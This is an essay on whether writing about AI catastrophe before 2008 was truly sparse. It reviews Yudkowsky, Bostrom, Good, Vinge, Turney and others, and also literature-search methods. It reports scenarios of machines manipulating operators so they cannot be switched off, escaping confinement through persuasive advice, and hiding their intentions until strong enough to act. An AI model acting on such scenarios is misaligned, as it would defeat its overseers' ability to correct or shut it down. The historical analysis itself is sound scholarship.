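# Whether writing on AI catastrophe before 2008 was truly sparse or only looked sparse

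## The claim that there was nothing to cite

An AI catastrophe is global harm, up to human extinction, caused by the behaviour of artificial intelligence. Researchers now study how such harm could arise and how to prevent it. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) traces the field's formal work to the 2000s and describes most earlier thought, including remarks by the mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good, as extremely speculative.

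Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom dominate the account of that decade. Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 to build safe advanced AI. Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Both reported finding very little earlier work to build on. If they were right, the field started almost from nothing, but if they missed older work, some of it may still be useful.

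Yudkowsky made the better-known statement in a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) edited for Oxford University Press. *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (Yudkowsky, 2008) mainly argues that the greatest danger of AI is that people wrongly believe they understand it. In the introduction to a draft dated 31 August 2006, Yudkowsky (2006) wrote that there was "virtually no discussion in the existing technical literature" of the global catastrophic risks of AI. He added that he had not neglected to cite the major works, because as far as he could tell there were none "as of January 2006".

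Yudkowsky made the remark to explain to readers why he had to argue from his own perspective about AI. In his other chapter for the same volume, on cognitive biases, he could quote settled science. The remark was not the result of a literature review.

### How much the statement claims

It is easy to shorten Yudkowsky's statement to "nobody wrote about this before 2008". He claimed a good deal less.

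In AI, "technical literature" means the papers and textbooks in which researchers set out methods and results, not popular books, magazine essays, philosophy, policy reports or fiction. Yudkowsky acknowledged an exception within this literature in a footnote. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig had ended the 2003 edition of their textbook with a section on the ethics and risks of AI, in which they mentioned Good's idea of an "intelligence explosion" (machines designing ever better machines) and called for further research. The passage is only three pages long, but it appeared in a book that many AI students owned, and it accounts for the word "virtually".

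"Major works" is a judgment of size and standing, and Yudkowsky set no threshold for it. Late in the chapter, he said his search had turned up mostly brief, non-technical papers, unconnected to each other, whose only major shared reference was Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, from a 1942 short story. So he found writing on the subject, but not a literature, meaning a set of works whose authors had read one another. A scattered paper can contain a good argument even if nobody takes it up.

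Yudkowsky's statement about major works could also be false even if his statement about the technical literature is true. He did not limit major works to technical ones, so a substantial book for general readers on AI as a threat to humanity would refute only the first statement.

The subject is also narrow, since it covers only global harm from AI. That excludes a book about hospital software that injures patients, and perhaps one about nuclear strategy, which may not involve AI. Yudkowsky could have known many books of either kind and still have written the same sentence.

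The phrase "to the best of my ability to discern" makes the statement a report on Yudkowsky's own search. He named no keywords, databases or fields, so nobody can repeat the search or estimate its recall (the share of all relevant works that it found). His examples of where the topic was missing give some clues to where he looked: the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth summer project, which contains the first recorded use of the phrase "artificial intelligence", and two well-known books, Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* and Marvin Minsky's *The Society of Mind*. All three are about how to build or understand thinking machines. They are good evidence that people who hoped to build AI did not discuss its dangers, but they don't show whether engineers, sociologists or philosophers who wrote on machines without hoping to build AI did.

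The date also matters a little, because the statement dates from January 2006, about two years before the book came out, and so does not cover work published in between.

### Why he thought the field was silent

Yudkowsky gave reasons for this silence near the end of the chapter, presenting them as brief speculation based on personal discussions.

Yudkowsky's main explanation is the history of the field. AI researchers had promised human-level machines and publicly failed to deliver them. He thought those who stayed in the field had learned a taboo against talking about human-level capabilities, and a stronger one against claiming any capability they had not demonstrated with running code. He used "Friendly AI" to mean both an AI with deliberately chosen, benevolent motives and the knowledge needed to build one. Under the taboo, a researcher who admitted to working on Friendly AI seemed to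 be boasting that her design was powerful enough to need it.

Yudkowsky also wrote that speaking openly of human-level AI was already daring, and that scholars who did so were tempted to stop there. Discussing machines beyond the human level was more daring, and proposing precautions against them more daring still. He also reported a more practical objection, that the problem was real but premature, and that anyone who attacked it now would produce "anti-science instead of science". He took this seriously, but answered that the necessary knowledge existed. It was scattered across decision theory, evolutionary biology, cognitive psychology, information theory and other disciplines, and no curriculum brought it together.

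The volume itself contains some evidence of the taboo. The cosmologist Martin Rees, who wrote the foreword, plainly wanted readers to take the book seriously. But on superintelligent machines, he asked only that we keep our minds "open, or at least ajar" to ideas that seem on the fringe of science fiction.

Still, Yudkowsky offered no survey or interviews. The taboo he described would have restrained AI researchers, but a sociologist who studied accidents or an engineer who designed control systems had made no failed promises about thinking machines and had no reputation in AI to protect. His account gives no reason to expect silence from them. His point about scattered knowledge also somewhat weakens his case, because if the knowledge that the problem required was spread across half a dozen disciplines, earlier discussion of the problem may have been there too.

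### Bostrom on the dung fly

In *Existential Risks*, four years before Yudkowsky's draft, Bostrom (2002) made a similar complaint about a wider subject. He sorted risks by scope (personal, local or global) and by intensity (endurable or terminal). A stolen car is personal and endurable, genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable. He called risks that are both global and terminal "existential", meaning that they could wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically" reduce its potential. An AI catastrophe could be global without being existential if it killed people on every continent but humanity recovered.

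Bostrom found it surprising "how little systematic work" there was on existential risks. He wrote that scholars had produced more work on the life-habits of the dung fly. He suggested several causes: the gravest risks would come from future technologies that people had only recently begun to understand, the subject was speculative and crossed many disciplines, and people dislike thinking seriously about depressing subjects.

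Bostrom's dung fly comparison is a joke, and he gave no count to support it. He was also writing about existential risk as a whole, not only AI. He put nuclear war second on his list of ways humanity might come to a sudden end, but later mentioned a "vast literature" on the strategic and political side of preventing it. Both remarks can be true only if most of that literature does not count as systematic work on existential risk. Perhaps it should not, since a treatise on deterrence may never address whether humanity would survive. But the example shows how much the apparent size of a literature depends on the label used to count it.

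Bostrom wrote very little on AI itself. "Badly programmed superintelligence" is the fourth of eleven entries on his list of sudden ends, which he ordered roughly by probability. In three sentences and a reference, the entry says that we might mistakenly give the first superintelligent machine goals that lead it to annihilate humankind. A later one-sentence entry, "Flawed superintelligence", describes such a machine taking over and carrying out its faulty goals, so that only a small part of a good future remains.

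The references are more telling than the entries. For the idea of a superintelligent machine Bostrom cited seven works:

- two books and an article by the roboticist Hans Moravec;
- a 1993 essay by the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge;
- a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil;
- a paper of his own;
- an online discussion of Vinge's essay.

He cited one work on how the goals of such a machine could go wrong, Yudkowsky's 2001 online manuscript *Friendly AI 0.9*.

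This is evidence that the literature was thin, because a philosopher collecting material on exactly this subject could point to only one analysis of the mechanism. But it is weaker evidence than two separate searches would be, because Bostrom and Yudkowsky were not independent. Bostrom cited Yudkowsky in 2002, Yudkowsky thanked Bostrom for comments on the 2006 draft, and Bostrom co-edited the book in which the chapter appeared.

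Bostrom also knew of other writing on machines that threaten humanity. In a note, he cited Kevin Warwick's book *March of the Machines* (1997) and a conference paper by Blay Whitby and others, *How to Avoid a Robot Takeover* (2000), in connection with the idea that robots of roughly human ability might exterminate us in a conventional war. He set both works aside because he thought this scenario was extremely unlikely.

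### Working well towards the wrong end

What Bostrom and Yudkowsky feared was a different scenario, and a few terms are necessary to describe it.

A superintelligence is a machine that far exceeds humans in nearly all intellectual work. This definition describes the machine's abilities but not its goals. Yudkowsky called confusing the two the "Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake", after the argument that because a superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, the future will be full of them. That argument doesn't show that the machine would try to bake them. Arguing that a powerful AI will wipe out humanity because it could is the same mistake. An argument for AI catastrophe also has to explain why the machine's objective would lead it to cause one.

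In his entry, Bostrom attributes the catastrophe to an error in the objective. Someone asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. The machine acts without malice, but it treats computing power, a means to solving the problem, as though nothing else counted. This is an extreme case of the specification problem, the gap between the objective written into a machine and the outcome people intended.

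Burden and colleagues retell another of Bostrom's examples to show why it is hard to close the gap with more careful instructions. A superintelligence with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible converts the Earth into a paperclip factory. Suppose its owners instead ask for exactly one million paperclips, after which it is to shut down safely. The machine makes them, but it can never be fully certain that it has counted correctly. Each recount raises the probability, so it has a reason to keep counting and to convert the planet into counting equipment. The general task of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users actually want is called alignment.

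Yudkowsky divided failures at this task into two overlapping kinds. In a "philosophical failure" the builders aim at the wrong thing, and would do no good even if they succeeded. In a "technical failure" the code does not work as they think it does. His example of a technical failure was a proposal, published by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard in 2001, to train simple machines to recognise human happiness in faces, voices and body language, then build the result into more intelligent machines as their basic emotional values. Yudkowsky argued that while such a machine is weak, it can produce smiles only by pleasing people, but once it is powerful it might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiling faces, if these satisfy the same test. Hibbard replied that Yudkowsky's analogy, with a neural network that had learned to classify photographs by the wrong feature, did not apply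 to reinforcement learning (training by reward) in general. He also pointed to a later design in which people's expressions of agreement help teach the machine what happiness is. Hibbard's 2001 proposal shows that at least one author besides Yudkowsky had published on the motives of superintelligent machines by then.

In Yudkowsky's "technical failure", the machine executes its code faithfully, so even this is not a breakdown in the ordinary sense. The steam boilers that Rees mentions in his foreword to the volume do break down in that sense. A boiler that explodes has stopped doing what its makers specified, and they can respond with stronger steel, a safety valve or more frequent inspection. These measures raise reliability, the probability that a system does what its specification says, but they don't help when the specification itself is wrong. A more reliable machine is then more likely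 to achieve the wrong goal, and if it is also highly capable, it will do more damage. An author can therefore write at length about machines that fail without discussing the danger Yudkowsky had in mind, and that danger can be described exactly in work that doesn't mention AI.

### Three positions

Readers can take one of three positions on Yudkowsky's statement. The first is that the literature truly was sparse, and even a thorough search would have found few authors who argued that an AI could do global harm by pursuing its objective. The second is that the works existed in other fields and under other names, and a search centred on AI missed them. The third is that the question is badly put, because looking in older books for a concept that took shape only later leads readers to misread what their authors meant.

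## The case that the literature was truly sparse

Writers had warned since at least 1863 that machines might displace humanity. A defender of Yudkowsky's statement can accept this but argue that the warnings never grew into an analysis that a scholar could build on. Such an analysis would have to explain why a machine would do global harm, consider what people might do about it, and give enough detail for others to check or extend the argument.

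### Thirteen entries in 130 years

Some of the best evidence for this view comes from a timeline of early ideas in Luke Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), posted on the web forum LessWrong. Muehlhauser, who directed Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute at the time, wanted to show how many people had contributed to the subject. He wrote that the ideas had developed gradually over many decades and had not come from "a Few Great Men".

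Muehlhauser listed significant new ideas and arguments about AI as a potential catastrophic risk, up to 1993. He left out work that dealt only with whether AI was possible, such as Turing's 1950 paper, or with when it would arrive. He called the list incomplete. Because he listed only new ideas, a work that repeated or deepened an older one got a cross-reference at most. Good's 1965 paper, which Burden and colleagues call "seminal", has no entry of its own because Good had already stated its main idea in 1959.

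The timeline has thirteen dated entries, and four of them rest wholly or partly on fiction:

- Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1921), in which robots destroy the whole human race except for one survivor;
- Jack Williamson's novelette *With Folded Hands* (1947), in which machines with orders to guard people from harm take over every part of life and lobotomise anyone who resists;
- D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), in which a computer built during an arms race between the superpowers takes control of the planet;
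- Thomas J. Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977), in which a self-improving program fakes its own death so that it can gather power in secret.

The 1966 entry also quotes Cade, a non-fiction author. He argued that governments would hand national decisions to intelligent machines for fear of domination by countries that had already done so, and that this would end in a single dictatorship over the Earth.

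Six entries rest on a passage in a work about something else. John von Neumann's lectures of 1948 and 1949 were about the theory of automata. He argued that below a certain level of complexity, a machine can build only machines simpler than itself, but above that level each machine can build a more complex one, and the process can become "explosive". The passages in the timeline don't mention any danger. The other five entries are for works by Turing (1951), Good (1959 and 1970), Julius Lukasiewicz (1974) and Hans Moravec (1988).

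The three remaining entries count as works devoted to the danger only on a generous reading: Samuel Butler's *Darwin among the Machines* (1863), Good's 1982 discussion of ethical machines and Vinge's 1993 essay. Butler predicted that machines would come to hold "real supremacy" over the world, but his recommendation that people destroy all of them at once offered little basis for a research programme.

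The share of fiction matters because some of the stories contain better ideas than the non-fiction does. Williamson's machines illustrate the specification problem by doing exactly what their makers told them to do, with horrible results. But a novelist chooses the outcome, so the story only makes it imaginable. A scholar would still have to argue that real designers would face the same problem.

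### What Turing and Good argued

Turing (1951) gave his warning, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, on *The '51 Society*, a BBC radio programme in which a panel discussed a guest's talk. He thought that once machines began to think, they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other, so he expected them to take control at some stage, as in Butler's novel *Erewhon*.

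Turing went directly from what the machines could do to what they would do, a step Yudkowsky later mocked as the "Giant Cheesecake Fallacy". Turing did not say what the machines would want or suggest any precaution.

Irving John Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing during the war, came closer to describing an AI catastrophe. *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959) is a lecture he gave at an IBM laboratory in December 1958. Most of it concerns the perceptron, a simple learning network designed by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt to recognise patterns. Good turned to the future only at the end. He suggested that a good enough machine, costing perhaps $100 million, could be put to work designing a better one. An "explosion" would follow, leading either to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race. He thought the important thing was to give the machines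 "the aim of serving human beings".

Good had already identified the machine's aim as the source of the danger in 1959, but he gave this one sentence and did not ask how anybody could give a machine such an aim. He expected the change to be abrupt, because an artificial brain would be of little use until it was nearly good enough to set off the explosion. His one practical suggestion was therefore to work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, which would lengthen the transition and give people time to adapt.

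Three years later he was more cheerful. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) expected the machines to solve the hardest problems of science and even to offer sound political advice, if "properly 'motivated'". The risk he saw was that rival machines might come into conflict, and his remedy was a single "oracle" under United Nations control. He added, apparently at least half joking, that if America and Russia built the first two, the machines would presumably meet at a summit and decide to connect themselves into one.

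*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) gave the argument its standard form. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines and set off an "intelligence explosion". Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

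He then remarked that it was curious how seldom anyone made this point outside science fiction. He may have meant the explosion, the need for docility or both. Either way, he was a specialist in the subject, and he reported much the same gap some forty years before Yudkowsky did.

The paper is long and technical, and the danger takes up only a few sentences of its second section. Someone had estimated the economist John Maynard Keynes's value to the world at £100,000 million or more, and Good thought an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much, "although the sign is uncertain". The machine might give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely, or it might make humanity redundant. Nearly everything else in the paper concerns how the brain might store memories and meanings. In his conclusions, Good repeated that the machine would be the last invention but left out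 the condition that it be docile. He also opened the paper by saying that human survival depends on building the machine early. Someone reading the paper in 1965 could easily have taken it as an argument for building the machine quickly.

### Why nobody could simply switch it off

Good's most careful treatment of the danger came five years later, in *Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970), published in the *International Journal of Environmental Studies*. Good was answering people who thought it would be enough to stand ready to cut the power. In the passage that Muehlhauser reproduces, the machine recommends that its operators be well paid and picks older men, who don't worry about losing their jobs. Later it replaces them with robots, so that nobody is left to cut the power. It has its opponents ridiculed, and if necessary imprisoned or executed. Good concluded that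 we must watch the "motivation" of machines as we watch that of politicians.

This is a real argument, and later researchers share its conclusion. A plan to switch off the machine assumes that people will still be willing and able to do so, and a clever enough machine can change both. But Good did not explain why the machine would try to stay on, which would require an account of its objective. The article also covers much else, including a classification of computers into thirteen generations and a proposal for "press-button peace" through computerised international cooperation.

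Good wrote that he raised the matter because he hoped people would have thoroughly discussed the implications and safeguards by 1980. He wanted somebody to start an association for this purpose. Nobody seems to have taken this up at the time, and the nearest equivalent, the Singularity Institute, came thirty years later.

Good's missed forecasts gave later readers a reason to ignore his warning too. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5, which puts it between about 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he guessed 1978, and in 1965 he thought an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not arrive within the twentieth century.

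In 1982 Good returned to the machine's motives. Philosophers had worked on ethics for 2,500 years without coming close to agreement, so he asked whether designers had to settle these questions before they could build an ethical machine. He did not rule out building the ultraintelligent machine first and asking it. This works only if the machine is already willing to answer honestly and accept correction, and his own story about the operators gives good reason to doubt that it would be.

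### Lukasiewicz, Moravec and Vinge

Lukasiewicz's *The Ignorance Explosion* (1974) shows how little the idea developed as it passed from one author to another. He wrote that human survival may depend on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, or that the machine may take over and make the human race redundant. The first half nearly repeats the opening sentence of Good's 1965 paper, and "redundant" is also Good's word. Lukasiewicz added that a merely intelligent person probably could not predict what such a machine would do, which, if true, left little to analyze.

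Moravec did write a whole book on the future of intelligent machines, *Mind Children* (1988). In the two pages that Muehlhauser cites, he wrote that such machines threaten our existence, because even machines only as clever as people would have enormous advantages over them in competition. He thought we had very little choice about building them, because sooner or later a deadly virus, an asteroid or some other disaster would strike, and a larger and more capable culture would be more likely to survive it. Since he saw the threat as coming from competition, his argument didn't depend on anyone giving a machine the wrong goal. He also treated the threat as worth accepting, so he had less reason to look for ways to prevent it.

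Vinge's 1993 essay is the most substantial of the three. According to Burden and colleagues, Vinge drew heavily on Good's intelligence explosion but said more about its consequences. He popularised the word "singularity" for the point when technological progress becomes incomprehensibly fast, and he wrote that if people could neither prevent nor confine the singularity, one possible result was the physical extinction of humanity.

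He did not think confinement would work. Imagine, he wrote, that you are shut in your house by masters who think a million times more slowly than you do, and that you can send them only limited messages. Within a few years of your own time, you could surely devise some "helpful advice" that would happen to set you free. A year of your thought would take about half a minute of the masters' time. The argument resembles Good's about the power supply, since in both the machine escapes by giving people advice that they follow. Both also have the same gap, because they assume that the machine wants to get out.

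### An essay that cited novels

The timeline omits at least one work that was entirely about the danger. In the summer of 1991, the newsletter of the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Association printed Peter Turney's *Controlling Super-Intelligent Machines*. Turney, a machine learning researcher at Canada's National Research Council, asked how people could control a machine significantly more intelligent than any human, and considered several answers.

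The simplest solution Turney considered was to give the machine goals in harmony with ours, but it might be too complex for us to understand well enough to do that. We might also approve of its goals but dislike its methods. People could threaten to destroy it if it disobeyed, but they would need something intelligent enough to watch it. Turney compared having such machines watch each other to trusting wolves to keep each other away from sheep. Asimov's laws, which forbid a robot to harm a human being, leave the machine to decide who counts as human. Turney also considered legal limits on intelligence, rewards and punishments, programmed love or fear, a sense of ethics, and a direct link to a human brain, and found a problem with each.

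The essay is brief, and Turney did not claim to have solved anything, but it is the most systematic survey of possible remedies among the works of this period. Because it appeared in a publication for AI researchers, it is a counterexample to the view that nobody in the field discussed the problem.

Turney's references suggest that the literature was truly sparse. Turney, an AI researcher, was writing about the control of superintelligent machines fifteen years before Yudkowsky made his complaint, and six of the ten works he cited are fiction. The others are a book by the psychologist B. F. Skinner, Turing's 1950 paper, a recent paper on a simple artificial agent, and an Asimov collection that he used for the three laws. He cited nothing by Good, who had by then been writing about the same problem for more than thirty years. Turney may not have searched very hard for a newsletter essay, but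 he had no reason to prefer a novel to a good analysis if he knew of one.

### What Muehlhauser got from reading it

The day after Muehlhauser posted the timeline, another forum user told him that it was probably not worth the time. Muehlhauser replied that the history might reduce hero worship and give people a better idea of how often others reach the same conclusions independently. He said there had also been a remote chance of finding a good idea in the old literature that he had not seen elsewhere, but that this had not happened.

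This gives some support to the case for sparseness. If the older works had contained a developed analysis that later researchers had overlooked, Muehlhauser would probably have recognised it. But he was reading in 2012, when Yudkowsky, Bostrom and others had been writing on the subject for over a decade. An idea familiar to a reader in 2012 could still have been available in an older book to a scholar looking for sources in 2006. Muehlhauser's own labels suggest this. He credited the 1977 novel with a version of the "treacherous turn", in which a machine hides its intentions until it is strong enough to act on them, and he took that term from a book Bostrom had not yet published. Historians may object to applying later terms to old texts, but a defender of the timeline can hardly use those labels to show that the texts were empty.

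He also said that assistants had done most of the work on the post, so he may not have read every item closely before making his earlier remark.

Another commenter complained that the list was "cherry picked" because it left out the many qualified people who doubted the idea. Muehlhauser asked who had criticised the idea before 1993. The commenter named no critical work from before then, and replied that people don't bother to criticise a hypothesis until it becomes popular. That is probably why the critics were missing, but a subject without a single published objection is at a very early stage, so the exchange helps the case for sparseness more than it hurts it.

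### Whether there was enough to cite

One objection is that Good, Vinge and Hibbard had all published work by 2001 that could be cited. Yudkowsky criticised Hibbard's proposal to train machines to value human happiness, and Bostrom had cited Vinge, so neither can have thought that there was no literature.

*Can Robots Be Moral?* (1974), an article by Versenyi, is a better counterexample than any of these. Muehlhauser gave it only a cross-reference, but posted a long extract from it under the timeline. Versenyi started from a paradox he attributed to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, that we want machines to be both independent and subservient. He argued that a robot would be perfectly safe only if we built into it an exact knowledge of all our purposes and needs, including those that might arise in future. A rule against harming people would not help, because the robot could not apply it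 without knowing what is good or bad for them in any conceivable situation. Making the robot identical to a human being would solve this, he argued, but would severely limit its usefulness. Versenyi thus explained the specification problem clearly and offered a reason why it might be insoluble. In the extract, though, he discusses robots harming human beings without saying that the harm could be global.

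A handful of short or speculative pieces over forty years is what people normally mean by a sparse literature. Roughly a dozen non-fiction pieces raised the danger in the 42 years from Turing's talk to Vinge's essay, including those two, and Good wrote five of the dozen. They appeared as a radio talk, an industrial lecture, a newsletter essay and articles in unrelated journals. Good and Vinge eventually had considerable influence, but mainly through the idea that machine intelligence might grow explosively. That idea explains why a machine with the wrong goal would be so dangerous, but not how it would come to have such a goal. On that question, the authors offered a sentence or two, or a story.

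Hibbard's proposal does address the machine's goals directly, but as a remedy. The argument that the remedy could itself end in catastrophe was Yudkowsky's.

On balance, the reply succeeds for writing about superintelligent machines. Versenyi and Turney both wrote pieces that a scholar in 2006 could have used, so Yudkowsky would have been wrong to say there was no analysis at all. But neither piece is a major work by any ordinary standard. Muehlhauser's search missed Turney's essay even though an AI association published it, so it may have missed other short pieces too. It is much less likely to have missed a whole book on the subject.

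## The case that the search was too narrow

A scholar who finds no major works on a subject may have looked in the wrong places. Every search is limited to certain keywords, databases, fields, dates and kinds of publication, and works outside those limits don't turn up, however many there are. Critics of Yudkowsky's statement can argue that earlier writers did discuss AI catastrophe, but used other words and published where somebody interested in building AI was unlikely to look.

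### How a boundary hides works

The most obvious problem is vocabulary, because the subject had no settled name before 2008. Good wrote about an "ultraintelligent machine", Turney about "super-intelligent machines", Vinge about the "singularity" and Versenyi about whether robots could be moral. A search for "superintelligence" in titles would find none of them. The University of Notre Dame Australia's *Tips and tricks for performing advanced searches in JSTOR* recommends trying synonyms when searching that online archive of scholarly journals and books, since an older article may call Sri Lanka "Ceylon". This works if the searcher knows the old name, but somebody who had never read Good would be unlikely to think of typing "ultraintelligent".

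A search can also miss work by covering too few fields, types of publication or years. AI researchers had little reason to look in the environmental journal that printed Good's argument about cutting the power. A database of journal articles will usually leave out Turing's radio talk, Good's IBM lecture and Turney's newsletter essay, and it may also leave out conference papers and technical reports. Muehlhauser ended his timeline at 1993, so it leaves out the twelve years before Yudkowsky's search.

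A search may miss an old work even when the database lists it. Ewald et al. (2022) examined 265 references that searches for medical reviews had missed, although the databases had indexed them. Of these, 30% had no abstract, compared with 11% of the references that the searches found, and 28% dated from before 1991, compared with 17%. Works without abstracts are probably harder to find because they give a search fewer words to match. These percentages may not hold outside medicine, but older writing on machines often lacks abstracts too. According to the University of Notre Dame Australia, 90% of the articles in JSTOR have none.

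### Recall and precision

Two measures describe how well a search works. Recall is the share of all relevant works that the search finds, and precision is the share of the works it finds that are relevant.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 50 relevant works exist. A search for one modern term returns 12 works, 10 of them relevant, so its precision is 83% (10/12) and its recall is 20% (10/50). A much broader search, for any work that mentions both computers and danger, returns 800 works, 40 of them relevant. Its recall is 80%, but its precision is only 5%, and somebody has to read through 760 irrelevant works to find the 40.

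The narrow search feels more successful because nearly everything it returns is useful. The searcher can calculate its precision by reading the results. But calculating recall requires the total number of relevant works, which the searcher doesn't know. So finding 10 of 50 relevant works feels much the same as finding 10 of 11.

We can't tell from Yudkowsky's description of what he found how much he missed, or whether he missed anything important. To show that he did, his critics have to point to the works he missed, or at least give some evidence of how many there are.

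### Dung beetles and human extinction

The only numerical dispute of this kind concerns human extinction. Bostrom's 2002 remark about the dung fly came without figures, but his *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) includes a bar chart of the number of papers on several topics in Scopus, a large database of academic publications, as of August 2012. The chart gives no exact values, but the bars show about 900 papers on dung beetles and fewer than 50 on "human extinction". Bostrom found it striking that academics paid so little attention to the more important subject. Popular Science's *Oxford Institute Forecasts The Possible Doom Of Humanity* called his complaint about less important topics "amusingly wrong-headed", because somebody will make a life's work of any topic that exists, which may be a fair defence of people who study beetles but doesn't affect the count.

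Schuster and Woods challenged the count in *Endgame Philosophy*, the opening chapter of their book *Calamity Theory*. They reported a similar search from March 2020 and added other terms and a second database, JSTOR.

| Search term | Scopus, 2012 (Bostrom) | Scopus, 2020 (Schuster and Woods) | JSTOR, 2020 (Schuster and Woods) |
|---|---|---|---|
| human extinction | fewer than 50 | 100 | 66,809 |
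| dung beetles | about 900 | 2,103 | no figure |
| genocide | no figure | 7,166 | 43,926 |
| extinction | no figure | 138,280 | 134,089 |
| existential risk | no figure | a little over 100 | a little over 100 |

They concluded that a huge amount of research existed and that Bostrom was too attached to "his own selective terms".

Their own Scopus figures support Bostrom's narrow point that far more papers are published on dung beetles than on human extinction. Both counts had more than doubled since 2012, but the ratio was still about 21 to 1. Bostrom's chart implies at least 18 to 1.

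The JSTOR figure of 66,809 probably includes many texts that contain the search words but not the exact phrase, so it is weaker evidence against him than it looks. A JSTOR search covers the full text of everything on the platform, and users have to put a phrase in quotation marks to find those exact words (JSTOR, 2018). Without the marks, according to the University of Arkansas' *Getting Better Results with JSTOR*, the system reads a space as "AND" and returns every text that contains both words anywhere, such as an article on the extinction of the mammoth that mentions human hunters. The guide gives the example of a search for Chinese culture without quotation marks, which returns more than 500,000 results.

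The figures suggest that Schuster and Woods searched JSTOR for "human extinction" without quotation marks. Their count for that term is almost exactly half the count for "extinction" alone. Half of the texts that mention extinction could easily contain the word "human" somewhere, but it is hard to believe that half contain the phrase "human extinction". In Scopus, the share is less than one in a thousand. They probably did use quotation marks for "existential risk", because far more than about a hundred texts in JSTOR must contain both words. If so, the JSTOR counts for "human extinction" and "existential risk" are not comparable.

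Their figure for genocide is more useful, because it counts a large literature that a search for "human extinction" would mostly miss. Whether the search should have found it depends on what the searcher is looking for. Schuster and Woods argued that genocide belongs under existential risk, because those who commit it try to remake humanity permanently by removing some ways of being human. Bostrom classed genocide as a local disaster, but he conceded in an endnote that "a great deal of academic literature" bears on individual existential risks. The only studies he described as rare were those of existential risk as such or of the risk of human extinction. He and his critics therefore agree fairly well about what literature exists, but disagree about which of it belongs to the subject.

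Bostrom has the better case on the count, but Schuster and Woods are right that counting a phrase mainly measures how many people use it. This is especially true of "existential risk". Bostrom introduced the notion in 2002, so a search for the phrase will largely find authors who took it from him or his readers. The same could be true of the vocabulary of AI catastrophe. But neither count concerns AI, so the dispute is only an analogy. It shows how a label can make a literature look small, but not that there was a hidden literature on AI catastrophe.

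### Estimating what nobody has found

Capture-recapture, a method from ecology, can estimate the size of a literature without finding all of it. To count the fish in a lake, a biologist catches some, marks them, puts them back and later takes a second catch. If a tenth of the marked fish turn up again, the second catch probably contains about a tenth of all the fish in the lake.

With literature, two people search separately and compare their lists. Let n1 and n2 be the number of works on each list, m the number on both, and N the unknown total. If the searches are independent, the share of the n1 list that the other searcher also found, m/n1, should be about the same as the share of the whole literature that the other searcher found, n2/N. Rearranging gives:

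N = n1 × n2 / m

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one searcher lists 30 works on AI catastrophe before 2008, another lists 40, and three works appear on both lists. The formula estimates a total of 30 × 40 / 3 = 400 works. The two lists together contain only 67 different works, which suggests that both searchers missed another 333.

The method can work well in the right conditions. *Use of the capture-recapture technique* (Spoor, Airey and colleagues, 1996) tested it on randomised controlled trials published in one journal, *Diabetic Medicine*, from January 1984 to October 1994. The researchers searched the medical database Medline and independently searched the journal by hand. They estimated that the journal contained 160 relevant articles (95% confidence interval 158 to 164) and that the two searches together had missed about two. The hand search missed articles through human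 error. The Medline search missed some because they had the wrong index terms, partly because until recently there had been no suitable subject heading for such trials. Early writing on AI catastrophe had a similar problem, since librarians did not yet have a subject heading for it.

But Spoor and colleagues had a single journal, a clear definition of what they wanted and many articles that turned up in both searches. An overlap of three works is much less informative. They note that the simple formula is biased for small samples and give a correction by the statistician Douglas Chapman, which adds one to each of the three numbers and subtracts one from the result:

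N = (n1 + 1) × (n2 + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

For the invented lists, this reduces the estimate from 400 to about 317. Their variance formula gives a 95% confidence interval from about 70 to 564, so the two searchers may have found anywhere from about an eighth of the writing to nearly all of it.

A worse problem is that the searches may not be independent. Suppose that only 80 works exist, 40 by AI researchers and 40 by engineers, and that the two groups hardly read each other. An AI researcher finds 28 works by AI researchers and two by engineers. An engineer finds 38 works by engineers and two by AI researchers. If each finds works at random within each field, their lists will have about three works in common. As before, the lists contain 30 and 40 works, so the simple formula gives 400, five times the true number.

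In this example, a work on one list is less likely than average to be on the other. Statisticians call this negative dependence, and it makes the estimate too high. Positive dependence makes it too low, and would probably distort a comparison of Bostrom's references with Yudkowsky's. The two men knew each other's work, so a large overlap might only show that they learned of sources from each other.

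If the lists have nothing in common, the simple formula requires division by zero. Chapman's version gives an estimate of 1,270 for lists of 30 and 40, but the confidence interval is too wide to be useful, running from below zero to nearly 3,000. Two lists with no overlap could come from a very large literature, or from two small ones whose authors never cited each other, which the information scientist Don Swanson studied in medicine.

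If writers on AI and writers on, say, accidents did work in isolation, their reading lists would overlap very little. A small overlap would then be no evidence that a great deal remains undiscovered. This is a difficulty for the case against Yudkowsky, because critics still have to find the works and read them.

### A planner that must not delete files

Some relevant works come from within computing, where Yudkowsky might have expected to find them. Weld and Etzioni (1994) presented a method for preventing software from doing harm while it follows orders. Their paper, written for the major AI conference AAAI-94, was titled *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, after Asimov's law against harming human beings.

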